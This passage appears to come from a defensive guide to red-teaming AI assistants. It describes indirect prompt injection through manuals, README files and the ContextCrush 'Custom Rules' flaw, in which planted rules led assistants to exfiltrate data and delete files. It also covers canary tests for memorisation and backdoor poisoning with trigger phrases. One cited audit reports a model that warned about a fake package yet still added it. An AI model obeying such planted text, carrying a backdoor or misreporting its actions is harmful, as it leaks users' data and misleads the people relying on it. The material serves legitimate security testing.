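The company can give its red team the design documents or only what an outsider would have. Nastaj's test for the bank is a good reason to share the documents. He had to get the assistant to reveal its system prompt to learn how the application used the name field, which he could have learned at once by looking at the code.

Nastaj describes another test in which extra access revealed a vulnerability. A logistics company let him use both its customer-support chat and the separate application in which its administrators read the conversations. He typed a small program into the chat, and it ran in his own browser, where it could harm nobody else. An outsider might have stopped there, because the chatbot accepted no files and had no outside sources of knowledge. But when an administrator opened the conversation, the program also ran in the administrator's browser,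 where an attacker could have used it to take over the administrator's session. The language model played almost no part in the vulnerability, which arose because the administrators' page displayed customers' messages without first making any code in them harmless.

An outsider's view shows whether a stranger could find the route. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the likelihood of an indirect injection depends on whether the attacker can discover the entry point, gain access to it and alter the data unnoticed. But if outside testers find nothing, that is weak evidence of safety. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that exercises ran from half an hour to two weeks. An attacker can take months or talk to a former employee. It seems better to build the list from full documents and then ask someone who hasn't seen them to try the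 worst routes. How far that person gets would help the company decide what to repair first, but a route would stay on the list even if they failed.

A second choice is how far testers may stray from the plan. Cybersecurity teams settle this in advance in a document called the rules of engagement. It defines the scope, the attackers to imitate, the limits that protect other people's systems, and the testers' legal position (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*). The pump manufacturer would need such limits if the team tested the live assistant, because a successful test could expose a real customer's log.

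A narrow scope can also hide the weakness. If the bank had asked Nastaj to test only the instruction field, he would have reported that the assistant refused harmful requests. The company can decide which systems the testers may touch and what damage they must avoid, but let them choose their route of attack. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting every untested source as a separate finding. Otherwise, if the report doesn't mention the support tickets, a reader may assume they are safe.

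### How the brief shapes the findings

The wording of testers' instructions affects what they find, even when the scope is the same. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways the instructions differ, including their length, whether they give examples, and how precisely they name a harm. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others gave a detailed list of categories.

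The researchers then ran an experiment with a language model as the attacker. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacking model produced 100 prompts for each version and refined them against each of five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

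Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category, and 17.3% when they named a specific harm. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%), and less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%).

These differences are modest, and some may have other causes. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so their apparent effect could be due to something else about those sets. The most general result is that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). This is partly because models refuse some harmful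 requests more readily than others. Still, it supports the conclusion of Feffer and colleagues that "coverage is largely a design decision, not a discovery", and an exercise that doesn't test for a harm cannot show that the system is free of it.

The study is weaker evidence about how people would search a deployed system, because its attackers were models trying to obtain harmful text, and none had to find a way into a document store or a case folder. A human tester told only to make the assistant misbehave might spend the week trying to make it swear, but the same tester would have a reason to examine the file tool if told to obtain another customer's log. The company should probably base its testers' instructions on the list of harms, set aside some time for unplanned exploration, and publish the instructions with the results. Feffer and colleagues consider a success rate impossible to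 interpret without the instructions behind it.

### The complaint that AI red teams skip this work

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams put little effort into realistic threat modelling. They compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the AI papers reported preparing for a test, scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. The cybersecurity papers covered more of the process, but none reported an attack on an AI component.

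This comparison covers only publications, and a paper on a new jailbreak has little reason to describe a network scan. At least one large company, Microsoft, has a red team that tests whole systems. The gap in the literature is still striking, and a smaller company that learned its methods from these papers could easily end up testing only the model.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity. Teams would write down a threat model and keep to it. They would base profiles of likely attackers on known incidents and the system's own records, and rank targets by how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do. The system's owner would define the scope of testing and protect good-faith testers from legal action. The testers would stay within that scope and responsibly disclose what they found.

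Opponents reply that AI systems are different in kind from other software, and that cybersecurity could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Some propose separate centres for reporting AI flaws, with their own rules. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whatever kind of component it runs through. This seems right for the pump manufacturer, whose worst attack route passes through a publishing process, a model and a file tool.

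*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues more broadly that red teaming, an exercise in critical thinking, has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models. It proposes examining the model and, separately, the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The inception stage would include asking whether the project needs AI at all. The pump manufacturer could similarly ask whether its assistant needs to change files or only read them. If reading is enough, the company could remove the tool for changing files before launch and would not have to test it.

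They also want threat models to cover social factors and the behaviour that emerges when components interact, and they point out that most AI experts neglect insiders. The count of 18 routes also left out insiders, because it rested on the assumption that every employee is trustworthy. A technical writer with a grudge could put an instruction in the manual without using a ticket.

Neither paper tests whether teams that follow its advice find more weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to probabilistic systems, and that many companies would find it difficult to get departments to cooperate as their plan requires. Sinha and colleagues' proposals are narrower and easier to adopt, and a small team could begin with the lists in this section.

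The lists also need regular revision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents become more exposed to attack as they gain tools and outside sources of data. If the pump manufacturer let its assistant send answers by email, the assistant would have a fourth way out. That would raise the number of candidate routes from 45 to 60, even without counting sending an email as a new action.

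## Testing the product documentation a system retrieves

Several routes on the pump manufacturer's list start in the manual. The team should test these early, because one altered page can affect every customer whose question matches it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a defence that inspects only the user's message will miss retrieved text.

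The number of people affected depends on how much they use the system. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month trial of a company assistant that retrieved passages from wikis, policy manuals, knowledge-base articles and product documentation. Its 55 users asked about 4,000 questions, some of them about troubleshooting. If one altered page had matched 1% of those questions, the model would have read it about 40 times that month.

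### Why models follow documentation

A request to forward a file is easier to miss in a manual than in a customer review, because a manual consists largely of instructions. Users also often want the system to follow those instructions. In several of the test tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user tells an agent to open a software project and follow the steps in its README, a text file that introduces the project and explains how to install it. The agent could not do this if it ignored every instruction in the file.

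*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the source of an indirect injection has no authority to direct the system. This is hard to recognise when the injection is in documentation, because the pump manufacturer's system prompt gives the manual as a whole authority by telling the assistant to answer from it. Some sentences in the manual may be ones that should not have that authority, but the model has no reliable way to tell which.

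Planted text can also do harm without giving the model instructions. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) notes that planted commands increasingly fail against coding agents, and studies malicious code placed among a document's examples. The agents treat the examples as official and copy them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) is a benchmark for a related kind of attack, which tampers with the user's task rather than replacing it.

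Newer models do notice some planted instructions. In one test run in *INFUSE* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing documentation when it opened a file of sample requests that also contained an instruction to enable remote access to the computer. The model identified the injection in its reasoning and continued its work. In another run, the older GPT-4o-mini exposed passwords after reading a fake audit requirement. Both are single runs that the researchers chose as illustrations. The remote access instruction was probably easier to recognise than a false step in a repair procedure would be, because remote access has nothing to do with writing documentation.

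### Where a passage loses its author

A customer's description of a vibrating pump starts as a support ticket, with the customer's name and the date attached. When a technical writer copies it into the troubleshooting page, the page's history lists the writer as the author, and the customer's name is lost before any AI is involved.

Next, an indexing program splits the page into passages, often of a few hundred words, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The document store keeps each passage, its embedding and any other details the developers wanted, such as the page title. If the writer had put the customer's words under the heading "Reported by a customer", the split might put the heading and the words in different passages.

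When a technician asks a question, the search program converts it into an embedding too and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest. It selects passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of how reliable they are. Customers' descriptions may even match better than an engineer's, because other customers use the same words.

The application then copies the passages into the model's input. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) reproduces a standard template for this step, which tells the model to answer strictly from the context provided and then gives the retrieved passages and the user's question. The template has no place for an author, date or source, so the model would not see these details even if the store had kept them. Developers include the instruction to stop the model from inventing things, but it also tells the model to rely on every passage equally.

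A developer could add the page title to each passage. In the pump manufacturer's case, the label would be "Troubleshooting manual", which is accurate but makes the customer's words look like the company's. The red team therefore has to trace the text past the document store and the page's named author to the customer who wrote it.

### How outsiders write in proprietary manuals

Support tickets are only one way outsiders' text gets into the pump manufacturer's manuals. *A Layered Security Framework* lists both support tickets and product reviews as legitimate channels into a knowledge base. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, adds logs and runbooks (written procedures for operators).

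Supplier data sheets are another channel. The company buys its motors and seals from other firms and appends their data sheets to its manuals. If a script downloads each new version, anyone who can change the file on the supplier's website can add text to the manual. A shared wiki is also exposed to outside changes when service partners in other countries can edit it, especially if a former partner's account still works.

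Testers can easily overlook translations. An agency might return a Polish manual that nobody at the company can read. A sentence added to that translation would reach only customers who ask in Polish, and a red team that tests in English might never retrieve it. The online manual may also let readers comment at the bottom of each page. An indexing program that downloads the whole page may store those comments as documentation, even though a person could tell them apart from the manual.

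*Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, which draws on assessments of dozens of applications, lists broad write access to the document store among the serious weaknesses its testers commonly see. If the store includes a user's email, anyone who emails that user can add text to the store. An attacker can also aim the text at one narrow topic, which makes the attack extremely difficult to detect.

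### How the pump manufacturer's assistant could give a harmful answer

The pump has a cut-out switch that stops it when inlet pressure falls too low, because running without enough liquid ruins the seal. A customer with a grudge files a ticket about a pump that vibrates and shuts itself off. The customer describes the symptoms accurately but also claims that the cut-out is faulty and that overriding it solves the problem. A technical writer copies all of this into the troubleshooting page.

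Some weeks later, the waterworks technician reports the same symptoms. The search program finds the page, and the application adds it to the input. The assistant opens the technician's log, which shows the pressure falling before each shutdown. A blocked strainer would explain this, but the log is also consistent with the manual's explanation. Because the system prompt tells it to answer from the manuals, the assistant recommends overriding the cut-out and cites the page. It may also mention the strainer, as it was fine-tuned to do, but a technician in a hurry might try the override first, causing the pump to run dry and the seal to fail.

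In this version of the attack, the model followed its developer's instructions, and no text was addressed to it. This is therefore not prompt injection in the strict sense, and a filter that looks for injections would find nothing. In another version, the ticket includes an instruction for the assistant to recommend the override to anyone who reports this fault. That is indirect prompt injection, and a model that resists injection might not follow it. The publishing process fails in both versions, so a company that only made its model more resistant to injection would still be vulnerable to the first.

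### ContextCrush

In early 2026, security researchers found a weakness of this kind in Context7, an Upstash service that gives coding assistants current documentation for software libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Context7 supplies the documentation through an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to models in a standard format. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the server had been downloaded more than 8 million times.

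Context7 let the owner of each library add "Custom Rules", instructions meant to help assistants interpret its documentation. The service passed these rules to assistants unchanged, with the documentation. Anyone with an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, could register a library, add harmful rules and wait for a developer's assistant to look the library up. Researchers at Noma Security, who named the flaw ContextCrush, demonstrated an attack in which the assistant searched for files containing passwords, sent their contents to an outside location and then deleted local files.

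Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers disclosed the flaw on 18 February. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that cleaned the rules and added other safeguards. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores, so developers cannot safely judge a library by them.

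The article calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* gives it an official rating of 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The public record in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), appeared on 18 August and repeats that score without adding its own. The rating is based on no harm to Context7 itself and high harm to the systems connected to it. For a company using the service, the severity would depend on what its coding agents could open, send and delete.

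HOL, a security vendor that tracks such records, still listed no fixed version on 17 November 2026. Upstash may have made its repair on its own servers, in which case users might not need to install a new version. A company could not tell from the vulnerability record alone whether it was safe, and would have to test whether harmful rules still reached its agents.

In this case, the weakness was in the service, which combined strangers' instructions with documentation and delivered both through a channel developers trusted. A tester could have found it with an old attack string, but only by registering a library and putting the string in the library's rules.

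### ReadSecBench

ContextCrush is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents obey planted documentation. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *You Told Me to Do It* using ReadSecBench, a collection of 500 real README files from projects in five programming languages. They planted instructions in the setup or requirements sections that would send out private data if an agent followed them. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's computer-operating agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the data reached an outside server that the researchers controlled.

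The attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time. Direct commands worked best. When the researchers phrased the instruction as a suggestion, the agent more often refused or skipped it as optional. Instructions presented as a team's request or a company policy had intermediate success. Direct commands may be hard to catch in a setup guide because most of the legitimate steps are direct commands too.

The agent also followed links to other documents. Instructions placed one link away from the README worked more often than those in the README itself, and success declined when the agent had to follow more than two links. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports a 91% success rate at two links, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated maximum of 85%.

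The paper also breaks the results down by the attacker's goal, with only seven attempts for each combination of goal and number of links. The file-upload attack succeeded six times out of seven with no link and seven out of seven with one. The difference between uploading a file and emailing it was much larger. With no link, the email attack succeeded once in seven attempts, perhaps because the agent had learned to treat email as risky.

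Kao and colleagues suggest that agents should follow no more than one level of links. This would keep agents from reaching documents more than one link away, but in their results, attacks placed one link away from the README worked at least as well as attacks in the README itself. The pump manufacturer should therefore test any page that its manual links to and the assistant can open, including pages on suppliers' websites.

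The researchers tested the other four models in a simulated environment, where they counted how often each one called a function that would have leaked data. The rates ranged from 46% to 79%, but they can't be compared with the 85% because no data had to leave the system for a call to count. A separate agent, OpenDevin, found the right file and issued the command to send it, but the transfer failed because its isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic. A red team that recorded only whether data had escaped would have counted that run as a success for the model.

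The study tested old models, and its agents had far more freedom than an assistant that answers questions about pumps, so its rates should not be applied to current models or to the pump manufacturer's assistant. Its findings about human readers and automatic scanners may be less outdated.

Kao and colleagues asked 15 people, mostly technical graduate students, to review three README files each and mark sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. The researchers did not mention security. No participant identified the planted instruction. Of the 45 reviews, 24 contained no comments on anything abnormal, 18 mentioned only grammar or unnatural wording, and 3 expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

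People may still be able to find such instructions when they look for them, and 15 participants is a small group. Even if 18% of all such readers would notice the instruction, about one in twenty groups of 15 would include nobody who noticed it. But a technical writer who turns a ticket into a manual page also reads mainly for clarity, so the pump manufacturer should not assume that ordinary editing will protect the manual.

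Most automatic checks did badly too. One rule-based scanner flagged 90% of the harmless files because it looked for program code, which installation guides are full of. Another, designed to detect prompt injection, flagged 30% of harmless files and 30% of altered ones, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart. Asking GPT-4o whether the file was safe worked better. It flagged none of the harmless files and 90% of the altered files with an instruction in the text, but only 30% of those with the instruction in a linked document. The question was very simple, and Kao and colleagues expect a more elaborate one could do better. A company that uses such a check should run it on every document the system opens, including linked ones.

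### The Context Hub audit

*"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (Mickey Shmueli, March 2026) audited Context Hub, an open-source tool that gives coding agents documentation contributed by its users. The audit used newer agents and examined the files they wrote. Shmueli discloses that he develops LAP, a competing tool that accepts no community contributions. His results favour LAP, so they would be more convincing if someone independent had repeated them.

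Shmueli wrote two guides to connecting a program to a payment or banking service. Each told readers to install a software package that did not exist. He served the guides from his own computer, so no real user could receive them. He then tested Anthropic's Claude Code agent on each guide with three models at four levels of reasoning effort, running each combination ten times, for 240 runs in total. A program checked whether the agent had written the fake package's name into the project. It also checked the project's instruction file, which the agent reads as guidance in later sessions.

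| Model | Fake package in the code | Fake package in the instruction file | Warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 runs | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Haiku, the smallest model, always used the fake package and never warned about it. Opus, the largest, never put it in the code, but sometimes recorded it in the instruction file as a project requirement. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package and added it anyway, so someone who read only its reply might have concluded that the attack had failed.

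The system prompt told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which probably raised the rates, but many companies, including the pump manufacturer, give their assistants a similar instruction. Shmueli also notes that the two guides differed in structure, so they don't provide a controlled comparison. When the manufacturer's red team tests the manual, it should check the notes the assistant saves as well as the reply, because the assistant could give a sensible answer about the strainer and still write in the case notes that the cut-out was faulty.

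### When retrieval gives readers the wrong documents

Retrieval can also give users the contents of documents they have no right to read. This can happen without an attack string, as when a customer asks an ordinary question about seals and receives an answer drawn from an internal report on a defect.

One of the three common causes NVIDIA describes is wrong permissions in the original source, which the document store then inherits. For example, an employee might have saved the defect report in a folder open to every customer. The mistake could have gone unnoticed while customers had to know the folder existed, but the search program finds the report as soon as a question matches it.

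Another cause is over-privileged copying. The indexing program that fills the store needs an account that can read the original documents, and developers often give that account access to everything. If the program does not also copy each document's list of permitted readers, the store has no record of who may read what, and anyone who can query it can retrieve confidential documents, even if the source system is secure.

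Updates may also reach the store late. The pump manufacturer might end its contract with a service partner at noon and immediately revoke the partner's access to dealer bulletins. If the store copies permissions only at midnight, the partner can still get the bulletins' contents from the assistant for twelve hours.

NVIDIA does not report how often its testers found each cause. But these are clearly deployment-specific vulnerabilities, because the failure is in the permissions or the program that copies them.

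### Testing with harmless markers

A red team can test all this without writing anything dangerous. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) includes tests in which a PDF file contains an instruction for any language model that reads it to add a meaningless code word to its response. The tester asks an agent to summarise the file. If the code word appears in the summary, the agent has followed the instruction. Other tests place instructions in a README and in a tool's response.

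The pump manufacturer's team should begin with a test copy of the assistant and its document store. The copy should have the same model, system prompt, search settings and tools as the live version, but with invented customers and no connection to outside servers. Before planting anything, the team writes a list of realistic questions about the vibrating pump and runs them to see which passages the search program normally retrieves and to check that the code word doesn't appear by chance.

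The team then submits a ticket containing a harmless marker instruction and lets the usual publishing process run. The technical writers should not know which ticket it is, though their manager should. If the marker never reaches the manual, the team records where it stopped and then puts it directly into the test copy of the page. The rest of the route still needs testing, because a different writer might let a similar instruction through.

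For each question, the team records whether the page was in the store, whether the search program retrieved it, whether the marker was in the passage the model received, and what the model did. Suppose the team asks 100 questions, the marker reaches the model 40 times, and the code word appears in 10 answers. The attack succeeded for 10% of all the questions, but for 25% of those where the model received the marker. The second figure matters because a change to the search program could double how often the marker reaches the model. If the model's behaviour stayed the same, the attack would then succeed for 20% of the questions.

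A code word tests only whether the model follows an instruction addressed to it. To imitate the false repair advice, the team can plant a harmless false fact, such as the wrong colour for a spare strainer's packaging, and ask about it. If the assistant repeats the fact as company guidance, false content can reach users by this route without any prompt injection. To test the tools, the team can use a marker that instructs the assistant to open an empty file created for the test. The team should repeat these tests with the marker in a supplier sheet, a translated page, a reader's comment and a linked document.

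A code word in the assistant's output shows that text from a certain source can influence it, but the team has to test separately how far that influence goes. A model that adds the code word might still refuse to send out a customer's log, since safety training makes it more likely to detect the harm. The model might also ignore the code word but still pass on a false repair step.

The team should test permissions separately, with one test for each cause NVIDIA identifies. To find wrong source permissions, it can log in as an ordinary customer and check which documents the source system lets it open. To find over-privileged copying, it can put a unique phrase in a document that only dealers may read, then ask about it as a customer. To measure delays in permission changes, it can give a test account access to the document, withdraw the access, and repeat the question every few minutes until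 the document stops appearing. Whenever the team questions the application, it should inspect the retrieved passages as well as the answer, because the model may have received a confidential document without quoting it.

Afterwards, the team removes the markers, updates the store and asks the questions again. It should also keep its test tickets out of the fine-tuning texts, where a deleted marker could persist.

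### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct fix is to control who can write to the documentation. The pump manufacturer could require an engineer to approve any procedure that comes from a ticket, checking for text aimed at the assistant as well as technical errors. If writers turn 30 tickets a month into manual text, the checks take five hours a month at ten minutes each. Review also delays useful corrections, and a tired or dishonest reviewer can still let a bad procedure through. The company could limit the work and delay by reserving the strictest review for pages about safety devices. NVIDIA similarly suggests tighter control of authoritative documents on particular subjects.

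Sometimes the company can't restrict who writes the text its system retrieves without losing the feature. An assistant that summarises a user's email, for example, has to read messages from strangers. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude outside email or search it separately, and letting them choose whether to search their own documents, their organisation's or everything available. The pump manufacturer could keep customer reports in a separate store and search it only when the manual has no answer, but customers would then miss some helpful reports. If customers could choose the sources themselves, many might select everything and forget about the setting.

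Origin labels record who wrote each passage, which the usual process discards. A label identifying the ticket's author would have to stay attached to the copied sentences through editing, indexing and retrieval, and the application would include it in the model's input. Kao and colleagues recommend something similar, with agents placing less trust in downloaded documentation than in the user's instructions. Labeling old manuals takes considerable work, because nobody may remember where a paragraph came from. The model may also ignore a label. Labels are more dependable when ordinary software uses them, for example by refusing to save a case note after the model has read a passage written by a customer. That rule would also block some legitimate notes.

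Readers can use labels too. The assistant in the *EvidenT* trial cited sources in its answers so users could see which documents it had drawn on. A citation to the troubleshooting page would have made the false advice look more credible to the waterworks technician, but a note that the step came from an unverified customer report would have been a reason to check with an engineer.

To keep users from seeing the wrong documents, the application can check in the source system that the user currently has permission to read a document before adding a passage from it to the input. This deals with over-privileged copying and delayed updates, but it slows each answer, and the assistant may have to withhold documents whenever the source system is unavailable. Copying permissions every few minutes allows faster answers, but old permissions still apply until the next copy. Neither method helps if the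 original permissions are wrong, so someone has to review those and keep reviewing them as employees create new folders.

NVIDIA also recommends checking that retrieved passages are relevant to the question. This check could remove an instruction about remote access from a page about pumps, but it would let through a false statement about the cut-out, because that statement is relevant to a question about a pump that keeps shutting itself off.

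## Testing a model fine-tuned on internal documents

When the pump manufacturer's assistant retrieves a document, the application can check whether the user is allowed to read it, but it has no such check for the closed support tickets the company used to fine-tune the model, because what the model learned from them is in its weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken a system in three ways. The model may memorise restricted text and repeat it to unauthorised users. Someone who can add or change training documents may plant behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or topic. Training on even harmless material may also make the model worse at refusing harmful requests or resisting injected instructions. Each weakness needs its own test, because a model that leaks no restricted text can still contain planted behaviour.

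Most of the evidence comes from experiments on models that researchers fine-tuned for their studies, rather than from red-team tests of products fine-tuned on a company's internal documents. The experiments show what can go wrong and which conditions matter, but not how often these problems occur in working products.

### Weights carry no permissions

A document store can keep a list of permitted readers with each document, but a model's weights can't. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack built-in mechanisms for fine-grained permissions. It considers cleanly separating restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities nearly impossible without damaging the model. If the model learned about a defect in a batch of seals from a dealer's ticket, the company has no built-in way to block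 that knowledge whenever an ordinary customer logs in.

The company could use the system prompt to tell the model what each kind of user may know, but it would then be relying on the model to enforce those rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark of company hierarchies in which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several interacting access rules. Newer models may do better, but a jailbreak might still get past the rules, and the restricted text would still be in the weights. The red team should assume that anyone who can query the model might recover anything in the training data, and then measure how easily they can do so.

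### The planted-secret test

The standard measurement comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The tester adds an invented secret, called a canary, to the training data and trains the model. The tester then compares the probability the model assigns to the canary with the probabilities it assigns to similar secrets that were not in the data.

The pump manufacturer's team could invent a six-digit service code for a pump controller. It would draw the digits at random, write the code into a few artificial tickets, and fine-tune a test copy of the model with exactly the settings it uses for the real one. A program would then take the sentence that contains the code, fill in each of the million possible codes in turn, and record how probable the model finds each version. Sorting the codes from most to least probable gives the true code a rank. Its exposure is

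exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits, the highest possible value for a six-digit code. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000, the middle of the list, it is 1 bit.

A secret the model has not memorised can still rank fairly high by luck. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the expected exposure of an unmemorised secret as about 1.44. Only about one in 1,000 unmemorised codes would reach an exposure of 10 or more by chance, so a single code at that level is good evidence of memorisation. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible secrets, so the team can't directly compare the exposure of a four-digit code with that of a six-digit code.

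A secret can have high exposure even if the model doesn't reveal it when prompted. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates. But the number began with 2 and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so simply letting the model finish the sentence would have produced a wrong number. A search program that followed the most probable branches found a number of this kind in about 100,000 queries. The team should therefore report both the exposure and whether the code ever appeared in an answer. To calculate exposure, the team needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. If it has only the model's text, it can count how often the code appears, but it will miss weaker memorisation.

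### What models memorise

Carlini and colleagues added one sentence with a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. The model completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits. They also trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose correspondence a US regulator had published. They checked ten real credit card and social security numbers in those emails and could extract three.

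These models were much smaller and simpler than today's, but the researchers also tested a commercial product, Google's Smart Compose. It suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, and Google trained it on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted random phrases between once and 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences. Even the most frequent phrase reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for their search program to extract it. This result offers little reassurance to a company with 20,000 support tickets, because a code that appears in 20 of them makes up a hundred times as large a share of the data as that phrase did.

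More recent work shows that where a secret appears in a training example can matter more than how often it is repeated. Each example used to fine-tune an assistant usually pairs an input, such as a customer's message, with the reply the model should learn to give. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 20-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-20b to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 invented customers to the training data, each with a random four-digit reference code that the model had to include in its reply. In some training runs the customer's message also contained the code, and in others the researchers blacked it out of the message. After training, they hid the code and measured its exposure, which could be at most 13.29.

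When the message contained the code during training, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, about the level of chance, but when the message did not contain it, the median reached the maximum after only 16. A model that can copy a code from the message does not have to memorize it. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed this by putting a different code in the message, and the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time.

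The pump manufacturer can use this result to sort its tickets. If a customer quotes a serial number and the support engineer repeats it, the model will probably learn to copy serial numbers. If the customer asks how to unlock a controller and the engineer replies with a service code, the code appears only in the reply, so the model can produce it only by memorising it. Replies of that kind deserve the closest inspection. The result applies when the model is trained to predict only the reply, so the company should check whether its own training program also makes the model predict the customer's message.

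A fine-tuned model may also leak text that appeared only in the inputs of its training examples. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The plans did not call for patients' names. The researchers then gave each model the text that came just before a name in the records, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue. The smallest Llama model produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after. But it named only 15 different people each time, and a larger Llama model produced fewer correct names after fine-tuning, 48 compared with 83 before.

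The hospital's records were private, so the correct answers before fine-tuning were presumably lucky guesses at common names. A red team that counted only the fine-tuned model's correct names would have mistaken many guesses for leaks. It should always put the same questions to the original model, and random codes help because they are almost impossible to guess. Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it, so the company can't assume that a name is safe because it occurs only once.

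### Why one planted code is not enough

The results of a planted-secret test can depend on when the secrets appear in training and how the size of the training steps changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed the model each planted code eight times, either early or late in training. When every training step changed the weights by a similar amount, median exposure was 3.68 for early codes and 13.29 for late ones. When the steps became smaller towards the end, as they do in many training runs, the order reversed, and median exposure was 8.76 for early codes and 1.32 for late ones.

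Other planted codes also affect the result. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the planted codes appeared four times, but they reached the maximum of 13.29 when mixed with codes that appeared more often. A team that plants many codes at once to save on training runs may therefore worsen the problem it is trying to measure.

The pump manufacturer's team should make its planted codes resemble the secrets it is worried about. If real service codes appear two or three times, scattered over several years of tickets, the planted ones should too. The team should run the test with the code hidden, with it visible and with it replaced by another, and keep a record of the training settings. A low result would apply only to the questions the team asked. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that hostile prompts might extract more than their tests did.

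### Planted behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. Planting a backdoor through training data is a form of data poisoning.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that having a large amount of good data does not protect a model from a few bad documents. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce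 gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The figure of 250 applies to training from scratch and to one simple behaviour, so the pump manufacturer should not use it as a safety limit for its tickets. But Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference, and the models still refused when the trigger was absent. Both models are old, and the experiments did not test whether such a backdoor survives realistic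 safety training. Still, the company has good reason to count suspicious tickets rather than calculate their percentage.

The attacker in these experiments could write whole training examples, but a customer of the pump manufacturer writes only the tickets. If the model learns only to predict replies, the customer can put a trigger in a ticket but needs a member of staff to write the harmful response. To teach the assistant to recommend overriding the low-pressure cut-out, the customer would have to get support engineers to give that advice repeatedly. An employee, a contractor who prepares the training data, or an intruder in the ticket system could write both the ticket and the reply. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied closely how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data.

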